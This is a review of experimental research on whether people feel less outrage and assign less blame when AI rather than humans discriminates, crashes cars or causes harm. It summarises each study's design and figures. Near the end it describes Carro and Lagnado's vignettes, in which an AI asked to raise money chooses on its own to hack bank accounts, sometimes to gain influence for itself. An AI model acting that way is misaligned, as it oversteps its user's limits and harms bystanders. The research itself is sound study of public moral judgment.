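The gaps in emotion are about twice the average outrage gap in the original experiments. They are also larger than the gaps in cognition for every type of discrimination, so people who read about discrimination by an AI may condemn it nearly as firmly as people who read about discrimination by a person, but feel much less emotion. That fits the idea that studies of anger and studies of responsibility would give different answers. The gap in moral behaviour fits it less well, since inclinations to act dropped as much as feelings did.

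Hu and colleagues also measured mind perception. Participants who saw more experience (the capacity to feel) in the decision-maker tended to have a stronger moral response, with a correlation of 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But most of the variation in perceived experience came from whether the decision-maker was human, with a correlation of 0.80. If we hold that constant, the correlation between perceived experience and moral response falls to about 0.25. So among people judging the same kind of decision-maker, those who saw more feeling in it responded only somewhat more strongly. Mind perception may still explain part of the gap, but it's hard to separate from everything else that distinguishes a human from an AI.

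The other experiments looked at how dangerous the discriminator seemed. For *When AI is sexist*, Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026) gave 337 people in Turkey and 342 in the United States a fake news report about discrimination against women by AI systems, discrimination against women by human experts or officials, or an unrelated topic. The Turkish participants recognised about as much discrimination in the AI report (5.80 out of 7) as in the human one (6.06). But they rated the threat to women lower for AI (4.52) than for human experts (5.56), a gap of about d = 0.68. The rating was 3.26 after the unrelated report. Americans also saw AI as less of a threat than human officials (p = .036).

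Unlike the outrage questions, the threat questions asked whether "artificial intelligence systems" or "industry experts" in general can damage women's health, so participants were rating a whole category rather than the events in the report. Akay and colleagues note that people might assume discrimination by AI is rarer. Someone who thinks so could be just as angry about the reported cases and still give AI a lower threat score.

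Participants also said how willing they were to donate, protest or sign a petition for women's equal treatment, and Americans were also asked about sharing posts online. In both countries, willingness didn't differ significantly between people who read about AI discrimination, human discrimination or an unrelated topic. Since the report on human discrimination didn't make people significantly more willing to act, the experiments could hardly have shown AI discrimination having a weaker effect. Akay and colleagues suggest that news about femicides in Turkey and reproductive rights in the United States had raised people's willingness before the experiments began.

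In their mediation analysis of the Turkish data, perceived threat added an estimated 0.22 points of willingness to act after the human report and 0.12 after the AI report. Even if we take those figures as causal, the lower threat from AI would reduce willingness to act by about a tenth of a point on a 7-point scale. In the American data, threat didn't reliably mediate willingness to act.

### Prices set by a manager or by an algorithm

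Prices are a useful test because customers can react to discrimination by buying elsewhere. In *Demographic Pricing in the Digital Age*, Duani, Barasch and Morwitz (2024) studied companies that charge people different prices according to characteristics such as age and gender. In one of their experiments, described in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination*, more than 350 people imagined shopping for insurance and coming across an article revealing that the insurer's prices depended on customers' age, gender and socioeconomic status. In one version a sales manager set the prices, and in the other an automated algorithm did.

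Participants thought the prices were fairer when an algorithm had set them, and were more likely to buy. *Demographic Pricing in the Digital Age* attributes this to consumers feeling less judged by an algorithm and seeing its decisions as less exploitative and more justified. This is close to the motive theory, but the suspected motive is greed or contempt for the customer instead of sexism.

However, according to the University of Colorado Boulder, algorithms didn't make prices seem more justified when those prices varied with time and demand, as in surge pricing for ride-hailing apps, or when the purpose was to charge disadvantaged customers less. Both exceptions fit the motive theory. A surge price applies to everyone who wants a ride at that moment, so using an algorithm doesn't remove any personal judgment. A manager who gives poorer customers a discount already appears to have a kind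 motive, and replacing that manager with a program can't make the motive look better.

Algorithms may also do well here because pricing is an analytical task. *Ruled by robots* (2024) summarizes earlier research as showing that people seem willing to hand analytical tasks to an algorithm but reluctant to hand over social ones. Most people would expect an insurer to calculate its premiums anyway. Many people think a human should decide which job applicants to reject, so a program that does this starts at a disadvantage that a pricing algorithm doesn't have.

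### When the decision is about oneself

People who imagine being turned down often find the refusal fairer when it comes from an AI than from a person. *For Me or Against Me* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments with 2,794 participants. In the first, business students at an Asian university imagined being interns in a workplace dispute. Either an HR manager or an "HR Artificial Intelligence" decided the dispute for or against them. Later experiments, mostly with working adults, covered decisions about how to allocate resources and who was at fault.

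When the decision went against them, participants saw the AI as fairer than the human and reacted less negatively. The evidence includes behaviour as well as opinions, because one experiment measured how well people performed a subsequent task, as a stand-in for their willingness to keep putting effort into the organisation. Choi and Chao attribute the effect to the belief that AI is unemotional. The first experiment is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers excluded 66 of its 243 students for failing to follow instructions or remember the scenario. Two of the later experiments were preregistered.

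Unlike readers of the AeonTech story, these participants knew only that they had lost, not that anyone had discriminated, so they had to guess whether bias was involved. Across seven studies in *Assumptions About Algorithms’ Capacity for Discrimination*, Jago and Laurin (2022) found that people assume algorithms discriminate less than humans do. People who expected discrimination were also more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey that Choi and Chao cite, 54% of those who saw racial bias in hiring and performance reviews as a problem thought AI would make things fairer, and 13% thought it would make them worse.

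People may therefore fail to suspect that a program is biased, and may be less angry if they find out that it is. How they react to known bias is weak evidence of whether they would suspect it. A null result like the Dutch one, which concerns responsibility for discrimination, doesn't show that people would notice discrimination against themselves.

The assumption that AI is fair can weaken. When Choi and Chao reminded participants that AI can be biased, the AI lost some of its advantage over the human. They also describe earlier research in which people who expected discrimination stopped preferring an algorithm once they learned it had been trained on past human judgments. Bigman and colleagues found a larger outrage gap among technology workers who claimed to know more about AI, so general familiarity with AI and specific knowledge of its biases may have different effects.

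Victims who do know that an algorithm discriminated against their group seem to care how it did so. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) reports four experiments and an analysis of an existing dataset on how racial minorities, women and older adults respond to companies whose algorithms discriminate against them. They responded more negatively when the algorithm had learned from unrepresentative data or used a stand-in for group membership, such as a ZIP code for race. A rule based on factual statistics about the group did not provoke the same increase in negative responses. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti propose that the first two make the algorithm appear to sort people into social categories, as a prejudiced human would.

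This bears on the puzzling result of the original Study 7, in which a generally humanlike program provoked no more outrage than a mathematical one. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti studied how people from the groups concerned reacted to one specific humanlike habit, sorting people by group. They didn't compare the algorithms with a human decision-maker, so their experiments don't show whether victims are angrier at a person.

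### Blame when an algorithm gives a sexist reason

The studies so far leave it unclear whom people blame when they don't blame the machine. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha report three studies with 1,153 participants on how people blame an AI system, its developer and its user for the same harmful decision. They first tested whether the system's explanations of its decisions affect blame. Simple explanations had no effect. When the explanation was plainly discriminatory because it cited gender or race, participants blamed the developer and the user more but did not blame the AI more.

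The researchers then varied other features of the cases. The decision's perceived fairness mostly affected blame for the developer, and its perceived harm mostly affected blame for the user. Across the three studies, neither had much effect on blame for the machine. The researchers also tried to change how autonomous the AI seemed, but this didn't work, so they read participants' written reasons instead. Blame for the machine depended mainly on whether people thought a machine can be blamed at all. Those who thought it can't be blamed declined to blame it, and the others blamed it as much as they blamed the humans.

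A middling average rating of blame for an algorithm can therefore combine answers from two groups, one of which is rejecting the question rather than excusing the conduct. The finding also makes the Dutch result less surprising, because people can clearly hold a public organisation responsible, and evidence of discrimination seems to shift blame towards the humans behind a system.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, found that the way existing inequalities were framed also influenced how unjust people considered the discrimination itself.

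### What could explain the split

The experiments that compare an algorithm with a person differ both in what they measured and in whom or what participants judged.

| Study | Measure | Target | Algorithm compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and colleagues, Study 2 | Outrage | Discriminatory act | Less outrage |
| Bigman and colleagues, Study 3 | Outrage | Company | No reliable difference in final ratings |
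| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | Responsibility | Public organisation | No less responsibility |
| Surdel and colleagues | Sexist motivation | Decision-maker | More |
| Hu and colleagues | Moral emotion | Discrimination by AI or human | Weaker |
| Akay and colleagues | Threat to women | AI systems or human experts in general | Less threat |
| Duani and colleagues | Fairness | Prices based on demographics | Fairer |
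| Choi and Chao | Fairness | Decision against oneself | Fairer |

The target is probably the most important difference. Deficits appear mainly when people judge the machine or what it did, and tend to disappear when they judge the organisation. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha tested part of this by asking about both the machine and the people behind it in the same cases. They found that evidence of discrimination affected only blame for the people, but their cases had no human decision-maker for comparison. The original Studies 2 and 3 had one, but the target wasn't the only difference between them, because Study 3 also asked the same people about their outrage twice. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign both the decision-maker and the target.

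People can get angry at an organisation over an algorithm. Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Fair to be Accurate*, ran three experiments on hiring and dismissal in which a company chose between an accurate algorithm that was biased against women and a fairer but less accurate one. The choice affected participants' moral emotions towards the company, which in turn affected whether they would speak well or badly of it. Both options were algorithms, so the experiments don't test whether algorithms provoke less outrage than people do. They do show that an organisation can become the target when somebody in it knowingly picks a biased system.

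Whether a study measures anger or responsibility also seems to matter. The best direct evidence is that Hu and colleagues found a larger gap in emotion than in cognition in the same scenarios. *Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes* (Albrecht, Korac and colleagues, 2025) draws a finer distinction, between holding a public body responsible and blaming it. Someone might accept that an agency must answer for its software without feeling that it has behaved badly. But judgments can also show the effect, as they did in the original liability study, which made intentional prejudice the test. The Dutch result may depend on asking a question about responsibility that people can answer without considering anyone's motives.

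The evidence on whether victims and observers react differently is less clear. In the original UK sample, women's outrage dropped less than men's when a program was to blame. Akay and colleagues found no such pattern for threat in Turkey or the United States, though with about 340 people in each country they could easily have missed a modest one. The people in Choi and Chao's experiments were judging their own losses, and they were more lenient towards AI. These groups differ in whether they knew that discrimination had occurred, which could matter more than whether they were its victims. To test the effect of being a victim directly, researchers could tell some participants that a program or a person had marked down their own application because of their sex, and tell others that this had happened to a stranger.

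None of these experiments compared a company with a public body while holding everything else constant. The two could plausibly provoke different reactions, because customers can leave an insurer but citizens usually can't choose another tax office, and citizens may expect the state to answer for whatever tools it uses. The country could matter just as much. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over a childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm. Dutch participants who remembered it would have had a vivid example of a public body hurting people through software, while Americans reading about AeonTech had no equivalent.

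## Blame for machines and people in accidents, dilemmas and other harms

Nearly all the experiments described so far concern discrimination. The motive theory does not predict less outrage when a machine causes a car crash, and several studies have found that people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same accident.

Reviews of the research can therefore reach opposite conclusions. In *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making*, a preprint of their discrimination experiments, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) list earlier studies in which people reacted less strongly to AI, including one where an AI's betrayal in a game played for money made people less angry than a human's. *How AI Reshapes Human Morality* concludes from other studies that people tend to blame AI more than humans when it causes harm. Findings support both conclusions because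 people react more strongly to AI for some kinds of harm and to humans for others, and sometimes the details of a single story reverse the difference. Most of these studies measured blame, so they are only indirect evidence about outrage.

### Self-driving cars

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) provides the clearest evidence that people blame machine drivers more than human ones. In the first study, 198 people each read six stories in which a driver's mistake caused a crash. The driver was a machine for some participants and a human for others, and participants blamed the machine more for the same mistakes. A second study, with 317 people and five stories, had the same result. The test statistics imply gaps of about d = 0.3, close to the average outrage gap in the hiring experiments but in the opposite direction.

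The situation affected blame much more than whether the driver was a human or a machine. In the second study, blame averaged about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones (such as having to cross the centre line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle) and 47 in complex ones. Participants blamed the machine more than the human in both novel and complex situations, while the results for simple situations were inconclusive. Franklin and colleagues had thought people might instead make allowances for what each kind of driver finds hard, and so be more forgiving of the machine in novel situations, because computers react quickly but struggle with the unfamiliar.

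Franklin and colleagues found evidence against the idea that people judge a computer's failures more harshly because they expect more of it. Participants who read about machines rated a mistake as more likely (5.35) than those who read about humans did (5.02). However, participants gave these ratings after reading the stories. Five crashes in a row could easily have lowered opinions of machines more than opinions of human drivers, because people have a lifetime of evidence about human drivers and very little about automated ones.

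Expectations about particular skills may matter more than expectations about driving in general. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) showed 206 people in the UK six traffic incidents, each in three versions: a near miss, a minor accident and an accident with injuries. Half of the participants read that the driver was a computer system with "an impeccable safety record", and half that it was an experienced human. In five of the six incidents, participants blamed the computer more than the human and trusted it less. In the sixth, which involved a bus, they blamed the human much more. A follow-up experiment found that this reversal occurred because participants thought a human would have been more likely to see that accident coming, and so had less of an excuse for failing to avoid it.

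Most of this research doesn't measure emotion, but the psychologist Peng Liu and colleagues came close when they asked people about invented crashes of partly automated cars. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, participants judged a crash more severe and less acceptable when the automation had caused it than when the driver had, and thought the victim should get more compensation. They did so whether the victim was injured or killed. The researchers suggest that automation-caused crashes may evoke stronger negative feelings. If so, crashes show the reverse of the outrage deficit.

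But the two versions of Liu's story differed in more than who was driving. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues point out that the automated system had a "malfunction" while the human was guilty of "inattentiveness". Most drivers have been inattentive at some point and can sympathise. A malfunction suggests a product defect, perhaps one shared by thousands of other cars. Some of the extra severity may therefore be a reasonable response to what the story implied.

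Some studies are exceptions to the general pattern. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites a study in which participants held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident. Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado's *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* cites research in which people blamed humans more than AI for aeroplane crashes.

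The pattern changes again when a person and a machine share control. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) describes an experiment in which 786 Americans read about cars with a main driver and a second driver whose job was to step in if the first made a mistake. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver made no mistake, but the second driver swerved into another lane and killed a pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the second driver did nothing, so both were at fault. The published version, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2019), reports that when only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

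People also blame humans who could have done very little to prevent a crash. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (*Scientific Reports*), participants mainly blamed the driver of a partly automated car, even though they recognised that the automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) found in *Not in Control, but Liable?* that people hold even the occupants of fully driverless cars responsible. Participants expected the occupants to foresee the possible consequences of using such a car, though they didn't think the occupants had more control over the driving. People who strongly blame a machine may therefore still blame its user.

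### Sacrificing one person to save several

The trolley problem from philosophy is a standard way to compare moral judgments about people and machines. A runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. Diverting it is the utilitarian choice because it minimises deaths. Refusing is the deontological choice, which here means following a rule against killing whatever the consequences.

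*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) compared a robot and a human deciding whether to sacrifice one person to save four, in two online experiments with 316 people in total. Participants thought the sacrifice was more permissible for the robot, and far fewer called it morally wrong when the robot made it. They blamed the human considerably more for acting than for not acting, but blamed the robot about equally for either choice. In three later studies, *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz) found that people blamed robots more for inaction than for action, and did the opposite for humans. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz) reported similar judgments of robots in the United States and Japan.

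So whether people are harder on the machine than on a person can depend on what it did. An experimenter who described only the sacrifice would conclude that people are lenient towards robots, while one who described only the refusal could conclude the opposite.

The psychologists also tested a military case, in which a human drone pilot or an artificial agent must decide whether to strike a terrorist at the risk of killing a child. Participants blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed the artificial agents about equally for both. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017) attribute this to people less readily seeing machines as part of a social structure. On this account, people see a pilot who cancels an approved strike as defying the chain of command, but are less likely to see a machine that way.

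A later study, *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), found that people blamed an AI more than a human, whether or not it acted. The 195 participants, all university students, read that a railway worker or an AI program either did or did not divert a trolley to save five people, then rated the behaviour on four scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | AI program | Railway worker | Result |
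|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 53.1 | 61.7 | AI's behaviour less moral (p = .033) |
| Blame | 44.0 | 31.6 | AI more to blame (p = .001) |
| Wrongness | – | – | No significant difference |
| Permissibility | – | – | No significant difference |

The result for morality is fairly weak, because a p-value of .033 is not very impressive when researchers test four ratings. The result for blame is stronger (d of about 0.47), and PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* reports that it held up in a third experiment. Whether the agent had diverted the trolley made no difference, so these students did not seem to hold the AI to a utilitarian standard. The researchers suggest that people dislike AI making moral decisions, which would explain why the students blamed the AI more without finding the act more wrong.

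The gap disappeared when the dilemma involved pushing someone. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a bridge into the trolley's path. Another 194 students rated pushing as much less moral than doing nothing (37.5 against 63.8), but rated the AI and the human similarly on morality, permissibility and wrongness. Zhang, Wu and colleagues argue that pushing someone to their death provokes an immediate emotional reaction, so people think less about who did it. If they are right, the most upsetting harms might provoke similar outrage whoever commits them. But it's hard to picture "an artificial intelligence program" pushing anybody, so some students may have imagined a robot, and others may not have taken the story seriously.

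Some of these judgments depend on more than the number of lives saved. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments about an accident in which a rescuer can save either one innocent victim or the two people who caused it. Participants judged a robot more favourably when it saved the innocent victim, and a web survey of about 19,000 people showed the same pattern. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people don't judge human lifeguards more harshly for either choice. They also accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but reject the same decision by a machine. Yet they let both human and robot nurses disobey orders that would violate a patient's autonomy. A general dislike of machines making moral decisions can't explain why they accept the robot nurse's disobedience, so people seem to have specific ideas about which choices a machine may make.

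### Insults, bribes and disobedience

Outside accidents and dilemmas, people can blame machines far less than humans even when they judge the behaviour to be nearly as wrong. Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, adapted 18 one-sentence scenarios covering six kinds of wrongdoing. In their second study, 281 people each rated six of these scenarios, either all about humans or all about machines. On scales from 1 to 5, blame averaged 3.88 for humans and 2.34 for machines, while the wrongness of the behaviour averaged 3.56 for humans and 3.41 for machines. The reported statistics imply a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations in blame and 0.1 in wrongness.

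Participants also rated how strong their emotional response was. Average ratings per scenario ranged from 2.60 to 3.93 for machines and from 2.67 to 3.94 for humans. The question wasn't specifically about anger, and the paper doesn't report a test of the difference, but such similar ranges make a large gap in feeling unlikely. In the Chinese discrimination experiments, by contrast, emotion differed more than judgment did. We therefore can't estimate a gap in outrage from a gap in blame.

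Participants thought the machines had much less ability to change what happened (2.01 against 3.60 on a 4-point scale). They called the behaviour intentional in 44% of cases for machines and 82% for humans. Maninger and Shank then used a regression to estimate how much blame people would assign to a machine and a human if they saw both as equally able to change what happened, equally intentional and so on, and their acts as equally wrong.

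| Kind of wrong | Example with a machine | Wrongness | Blame after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A weight-loss kiosk comments on how fat a customer looks | Worse from a human | No reliable difference |
| Unfairness | A robot referee favours one team | No reliable difference | More for the machine |
| Betrayal | A robot mascot boos its own school | No reliable difference | Less for the machine |
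| Subversion | A robot turns away from a user who is questioning its work | Worse from a human | No reliable difference |
| Degradation | A robot charges its spare battery on top of a corpse | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Oppression | An automated HR system bans bright clothes | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

The row on unfairness is the most relevant to hiring. It suggests that people blame an unfair machine less than an unfair person mainly because they see less intention and ability behind its actions, which is close to Bigman and colleagues' account. But the wording of one unfairness scenario put the human at a disadvantage, because the human referee was "intentionally" making bad calls, while the robot referee was only making them.

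Maninger and Shank conclude that a machine that directly harms someone gets about as much blame as a human would, but this holds only after adjusting for the fact that people see machines as less able and less intentional. The harms in their scenarios were also mostly insults, so the conclusion may not apply to injuries.

Qiao and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that people judge humans harshly for bad intentions and unfair behaviour, but judge AI mainly by outcomes, especially when someone gets physically hurt. This difference can reconcile much of the evidence above with the research on crashes. The human in a bribery story looks worse for having meant to do it, whereas nobody intends a crash, so a lack of intention doesn't make the machine look better. This explanation fits the broad pattern but not the bus or aeroplane accidents or the rescue dilemmas, where people's expectations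 of each agent also seem to matter.

### Studies that found no difference

Two recent studies found that people blamed machines and humans about equally. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three experiments with 628 participants. The experiments described situations in driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine, acting independently, both contributed to a harm. Participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, and blamed humans and machines equally for doing so. In the third experiment, the more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was human.

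The result from Meier and colleagues differs from the finding by Awad and colleagues that people blame the machine less than the human when both make mistakes. In the stories Awad and colleagues used, one driver was supposed to supervise the other, whereas Meier and colleagues made both agents autonomous. People may hold a supervisor partly responsible for a supervised machine's mistakes, and hold an autonomous machine responsible for its own. But the experiments by Meier and colleagues averaged only about 210 participants each, so they could have missed a small difference.

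In the other study, Qiao and colleagues had 298 people read about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after using a mental health service. The service was either an AI assistant or a human therapist on a helpline, and it responded with high, medium or low empathy. Participants blamed the AI and the human about equally at every level of empathy, even though they thought the human was better able to foresee the outcome when empathy was medium or low.

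This null result can rule out only a very large difference between the two therapists. Each of the six versions had only about 50 people, and the researchers used a strict correction for multiple comparisons. To count as significant, a gap would have had to be roughly d = 0.7, twice the average outrage gap in the hiring experiments.

Participants also rated how much they blamed the founder of the service and the clinician who had recommended it. Blame for the therapist, founder and clinician together was higher in the AI version, by about d = 0.55. Participants mostly blamed the therapist when an uncaring therapist was human, whereas they blamed the AI, the founder and the clinician to a similar extent when it was an AI. One participant wrote that the founder should have trained the software better "before playing with people's lives". A study that asked only about the therapist would have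 found no difference between AI and human and missed the extra blame for the founder and clinician.

### A pooled estimate of responsibility

Results are mixed, and the best available estimate of the average effect comes from *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), which combined studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial partner that performed equally well. Across 12 studies, participants attributed less responsibility to the artificial partner than to the human one (g = −0.51, 95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.30).

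The size of the gap varied a lot around that average, and about 82% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance. The reported figures imply that the true gaps had a standard deviation of very roughly 0.3, so a new study of the same kind could plausibly find a very large gap or none at all.

The size of the gap also depended on whether the interaction was real:

| Type of study | Number of studies | Gap in responsibility (g) | 95% confidence interval |
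|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined interaction, online | 9 | −0.63 | −0.85 to −0.41 |
| Real-time interaction, in a laboratory | 3 | −0.19 | −0.59 to 0.21 |

The gap was much smaller in the laboratory, and not statistically significant. This may be because people reading a story know little about the partner except the label "AI", so they rely on stereotypes, while people in a laboratory can watch the partner do the job. If so, vignettes exaggerate how differently people treat machines. But every imagined interaction took place online and every real one in a laboratory, so Zhou and colleagues can't separate the effect of realism from the effect of setting. There were also only three laboratory studies, so the interval for their result is wide enough to include the overall average of −0.51.

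This estimate and the research on self-driving cars cover different situations, so they don't contradict each other. Zhou and colleagues included only studies in which participants interacted with the partner or imagined doing so, and excluded those in which participants just observed. People who read about a stranger's car crash, or hear that a company's software rejected women, are observers.

Their measure of responsibility includes credit as well as blame. Giving a robot less credit for winning a game contributes to the gap in the same way as giving it less blame for losing. They analysed 23 types of response, none of which was outrage. The nearest were ratings of how pleasant or intense people's feelings were during the interaction, and those did not differ significantly between human and artificial partners. The estimate is good evidence that people see machine partners as less responsible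 for outcomes, but it is little evidence of how angry the public would be at a machine that harmed somebody.

### What short invented stories leave out

Nearly all these findings come from stories that researchers made up, and the choice of story can determine the result. If Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues had used only their bus incident, they would have reported that people blame human drivers more. They found the opposite because they tested six incidents. Many experiments test only one or two. A large sample makes the result for one story more precise, but it doesn't make the story more representative.

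Readers of the stories also learn at once who was driving and what went wrong. After a real accident, investigators may take months to establish whether the software or the driver was at fault, and the company may dispute their findings. People who are unsure about the cause could be less angry, or they could suspect a cover-up and become angrier. We can't learn which from an experiment that states the cause as a fact.

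Vignettes are especially poor at measuring how long anger lasts, because participants usually rate their reactions straight after reading, and then the study ends. A biased recruiter might provoke slightly more anger than a biased program, but people might forget the recruiter within a week and keep encountering the program. The immediate ratings would then be misleading about which causes more lasting resentment. Anger at the recruiter could also last longer, since a person with a name and a face may be easier to remember.

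Ratings of outrage can't be used to predict what people would do, because complaining to a regulator or changing insurers takes more effort than moving a slider. Some studies ask about willingness to protest or sign a petition, but people often don't do what they say they would. The effect of a small gap in anger on behaviour could range from negligible to decisive, depending on how close people already are to acting.

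Franklin and colleagues argue that their experiments understate how differently the public would treat machines and humans. Each participant read a neutral description alone, whereas people usually hear about a crash from journalists and discuss it with others. If journalists also lean slightly towards blaming the machine, and people tend to adopt the majority view around them, a small initial difference could grow into a large one. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. The same process could just as easily enlarge an outrage deficit as extra blame for a self-driving car.

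The evidence is also limited because much of it concerns older or simpler technology. Zhou and colleagues searched for studies in February 2024 and found none on generative AI that met their criteria. Most of the artificial partners in their review used fixed rules or traditional machine learning, or had a human secretly controlling them. Maninger and Shank wrote about kiosks and robot mascots, and left readers to imagine what each machine looked like. Even in the 2025 therapist study, the AI with medium empathy just followed a script.

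People may well react differently to today's AI agents, which can plan and carry out long tasks and explain themselves fluently. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) suggests that people judge machines more as they judge humans when the machines seem to have more agency. Hu and colleagues strengthened people's moral responses to an AI's discrimination by making the AI seem more human and raising people's expectations of it. To make an AI seem capable of independent thought, they had some participants read about Claude 3, a chatbot from 2024 that had apparently noticed it was being tested. But in the original hiring experiments, a program described as "just like a human being" provoked no more outrage than a mathematical one. More capable agents might therefore attract more blame without making people any angrier.

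## How blame is divided among the machine, its user, its developer and the company

When people blame a machine less than they would blame a person for the same act, the rest of the blame might fall on the people who built or used the machine, or on nobody. Philosophers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which it would be unfair to blame anybody for what an autonomous system does. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) gives the example of an AI triage tool that wrongly ranks a patient as low priority, and the patient dies. Other researchers worry about scapegoating, in which people blame the AI and its makers escape blame. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) lists as an open question whether blame is zero-sum, so that any blame an AI receives reduces the blame on others.

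### A bank hacked by an AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with one basic story. A man asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". He doesn't mention crime, but the AI decides that hacking is the best method, breaks into hundreds of bank accounts and causes millions of dollars in losses. British and American participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame every party fully.

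In the second experiment, with just over 50 people per version, the researchers varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| What the AI decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor means: Brown ordered it to hack the bank | 86.76 | 47.47 |
| The means: Brown asked only for money | 49.73 | 73.75 |
| Both the goal and the means | 49.44 | 73.23 |

Participants put most of the blame on whoever had chosen to hack the bank. Brown's score in the last row is surprising, because in that version he asks for nothing. He only mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI hacks the bank because it infers that money would increase its own influence. Participants still blamed Brown as much as when he had asked for money. They also blamed the AI no more for pursuing its own goal than for choosing illegal means to achieve Brown's.

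An AI can be the most blamed party in a case and still be blamed less than a person would be for the same decision. In their third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of the AI and its user, so the AI tells Brown to "generate money quickly" and Brown decides to hack the bank. His blame averaged 93.93. The AI that made the same decision (second row) had scored 73.75, which was 24 points more than its user but 20 points less than Brown.

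The same comparison is possible for every role in the story:

| Role | Blame for a person | Blame for an AI | Gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for money, without mentioning crime | 49.73 | 25.90 | 0.73 |
| Chose to hack the bank | 93.93 | 73.75 | 0.94 |
| Ordered the other party to hack the bank | 86.76 | 57.30 | 0.99 |
| Hacked the bank on the other's orders | 87.14 | 47.47 | 1.51 |

Participants blamed the AI less in all four roles, and the gap was much larger than the average outrage gap of about 0.35 in the hiring experiments. It was largest for following orders, where having an order reduced the AI's blame by 26 points and a person's by 7. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous. People assume that a person who obeys a criminal order shares its aim, because he could have refused, but they may think an AI has less choice.

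The two parties' blame scores total about 123 when the AI chose the hacking and about 120 when Brown chose it. The similar totals could mean that participants divided a fixed amount of blame differently, but they could also arise without any transfer of blame. If people blame humans more than AI in any role, the human's extra points and the AI's missing points would roughly cancel out in both versions.

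These comparisons are also weaker than they look in the tables, because the researchers recruited participants for the original and swapped stories separately instead of randomly assigning people to one or the other. The group that read the swapped stories was about seven years older on average. Age alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large. But in the swapped stories the AI wanted the money to launch its own political campaign, which some readers may have found hard to take seriously, and an implausible villain might well attract less blame.

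### Adding a negligent developer, or splitting the AI in two

None of those stories mentioned the company that made the AI. In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had not done proper security tests, which experts said could have anticipated the failure. In the fifth, they left the developer out and split the AI into a language model, which interpreted the request and planned the steps, and a tool, which carried them out. This table shows the blame in the versions where Brown asked only for money. The first experiment, with 50 people, used the basic story, and the second added that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign.

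| Party | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 4: developer added | Experiment 5: AI split in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 45.0 | 49.73 | 36.42 | 28.23 |
| AI | 78.4 | 73.75 | 68.49 | 69.94 (language model), 79.25 (tool) |
| Developer | – | – | 82.23 | – |

The developer became the most blamed party, at 82 points, significantly ahead of the AI. The other two parties lost far fewer points than that, so most of the developer's blame was new. This is evidence against blame being zero-sum, at least when people can rate each party freely. The ratings also suggest that most participants who blamed the AI in the earlier stories were blaming the machine itself rather than its makers, whom they couldn't rate. Blame for the AI was 74 in those stories and still 68 when participants could also rate the developer.

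Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding the developer in the fourth experiment reduced judgments of the user, Brown, but not of the AI. For blame, the evidence is weak. Brown's score was 13 points lower than in the second experiment (p = .044), but the analysis did not show that it fell reliably more than the AI's. The fourth experiment also left out Brown's political campaign, so the first experiment is a closer match. Brown's blame score was less than 9 points lower than in the first experiment, a difference that could easily be chance. But the new story gave people an extra reason to blame Brown, because he went grocery shopping while the AI worked unsupervised, so the developer may have drawn more blame away from him than the raw scores suggest.

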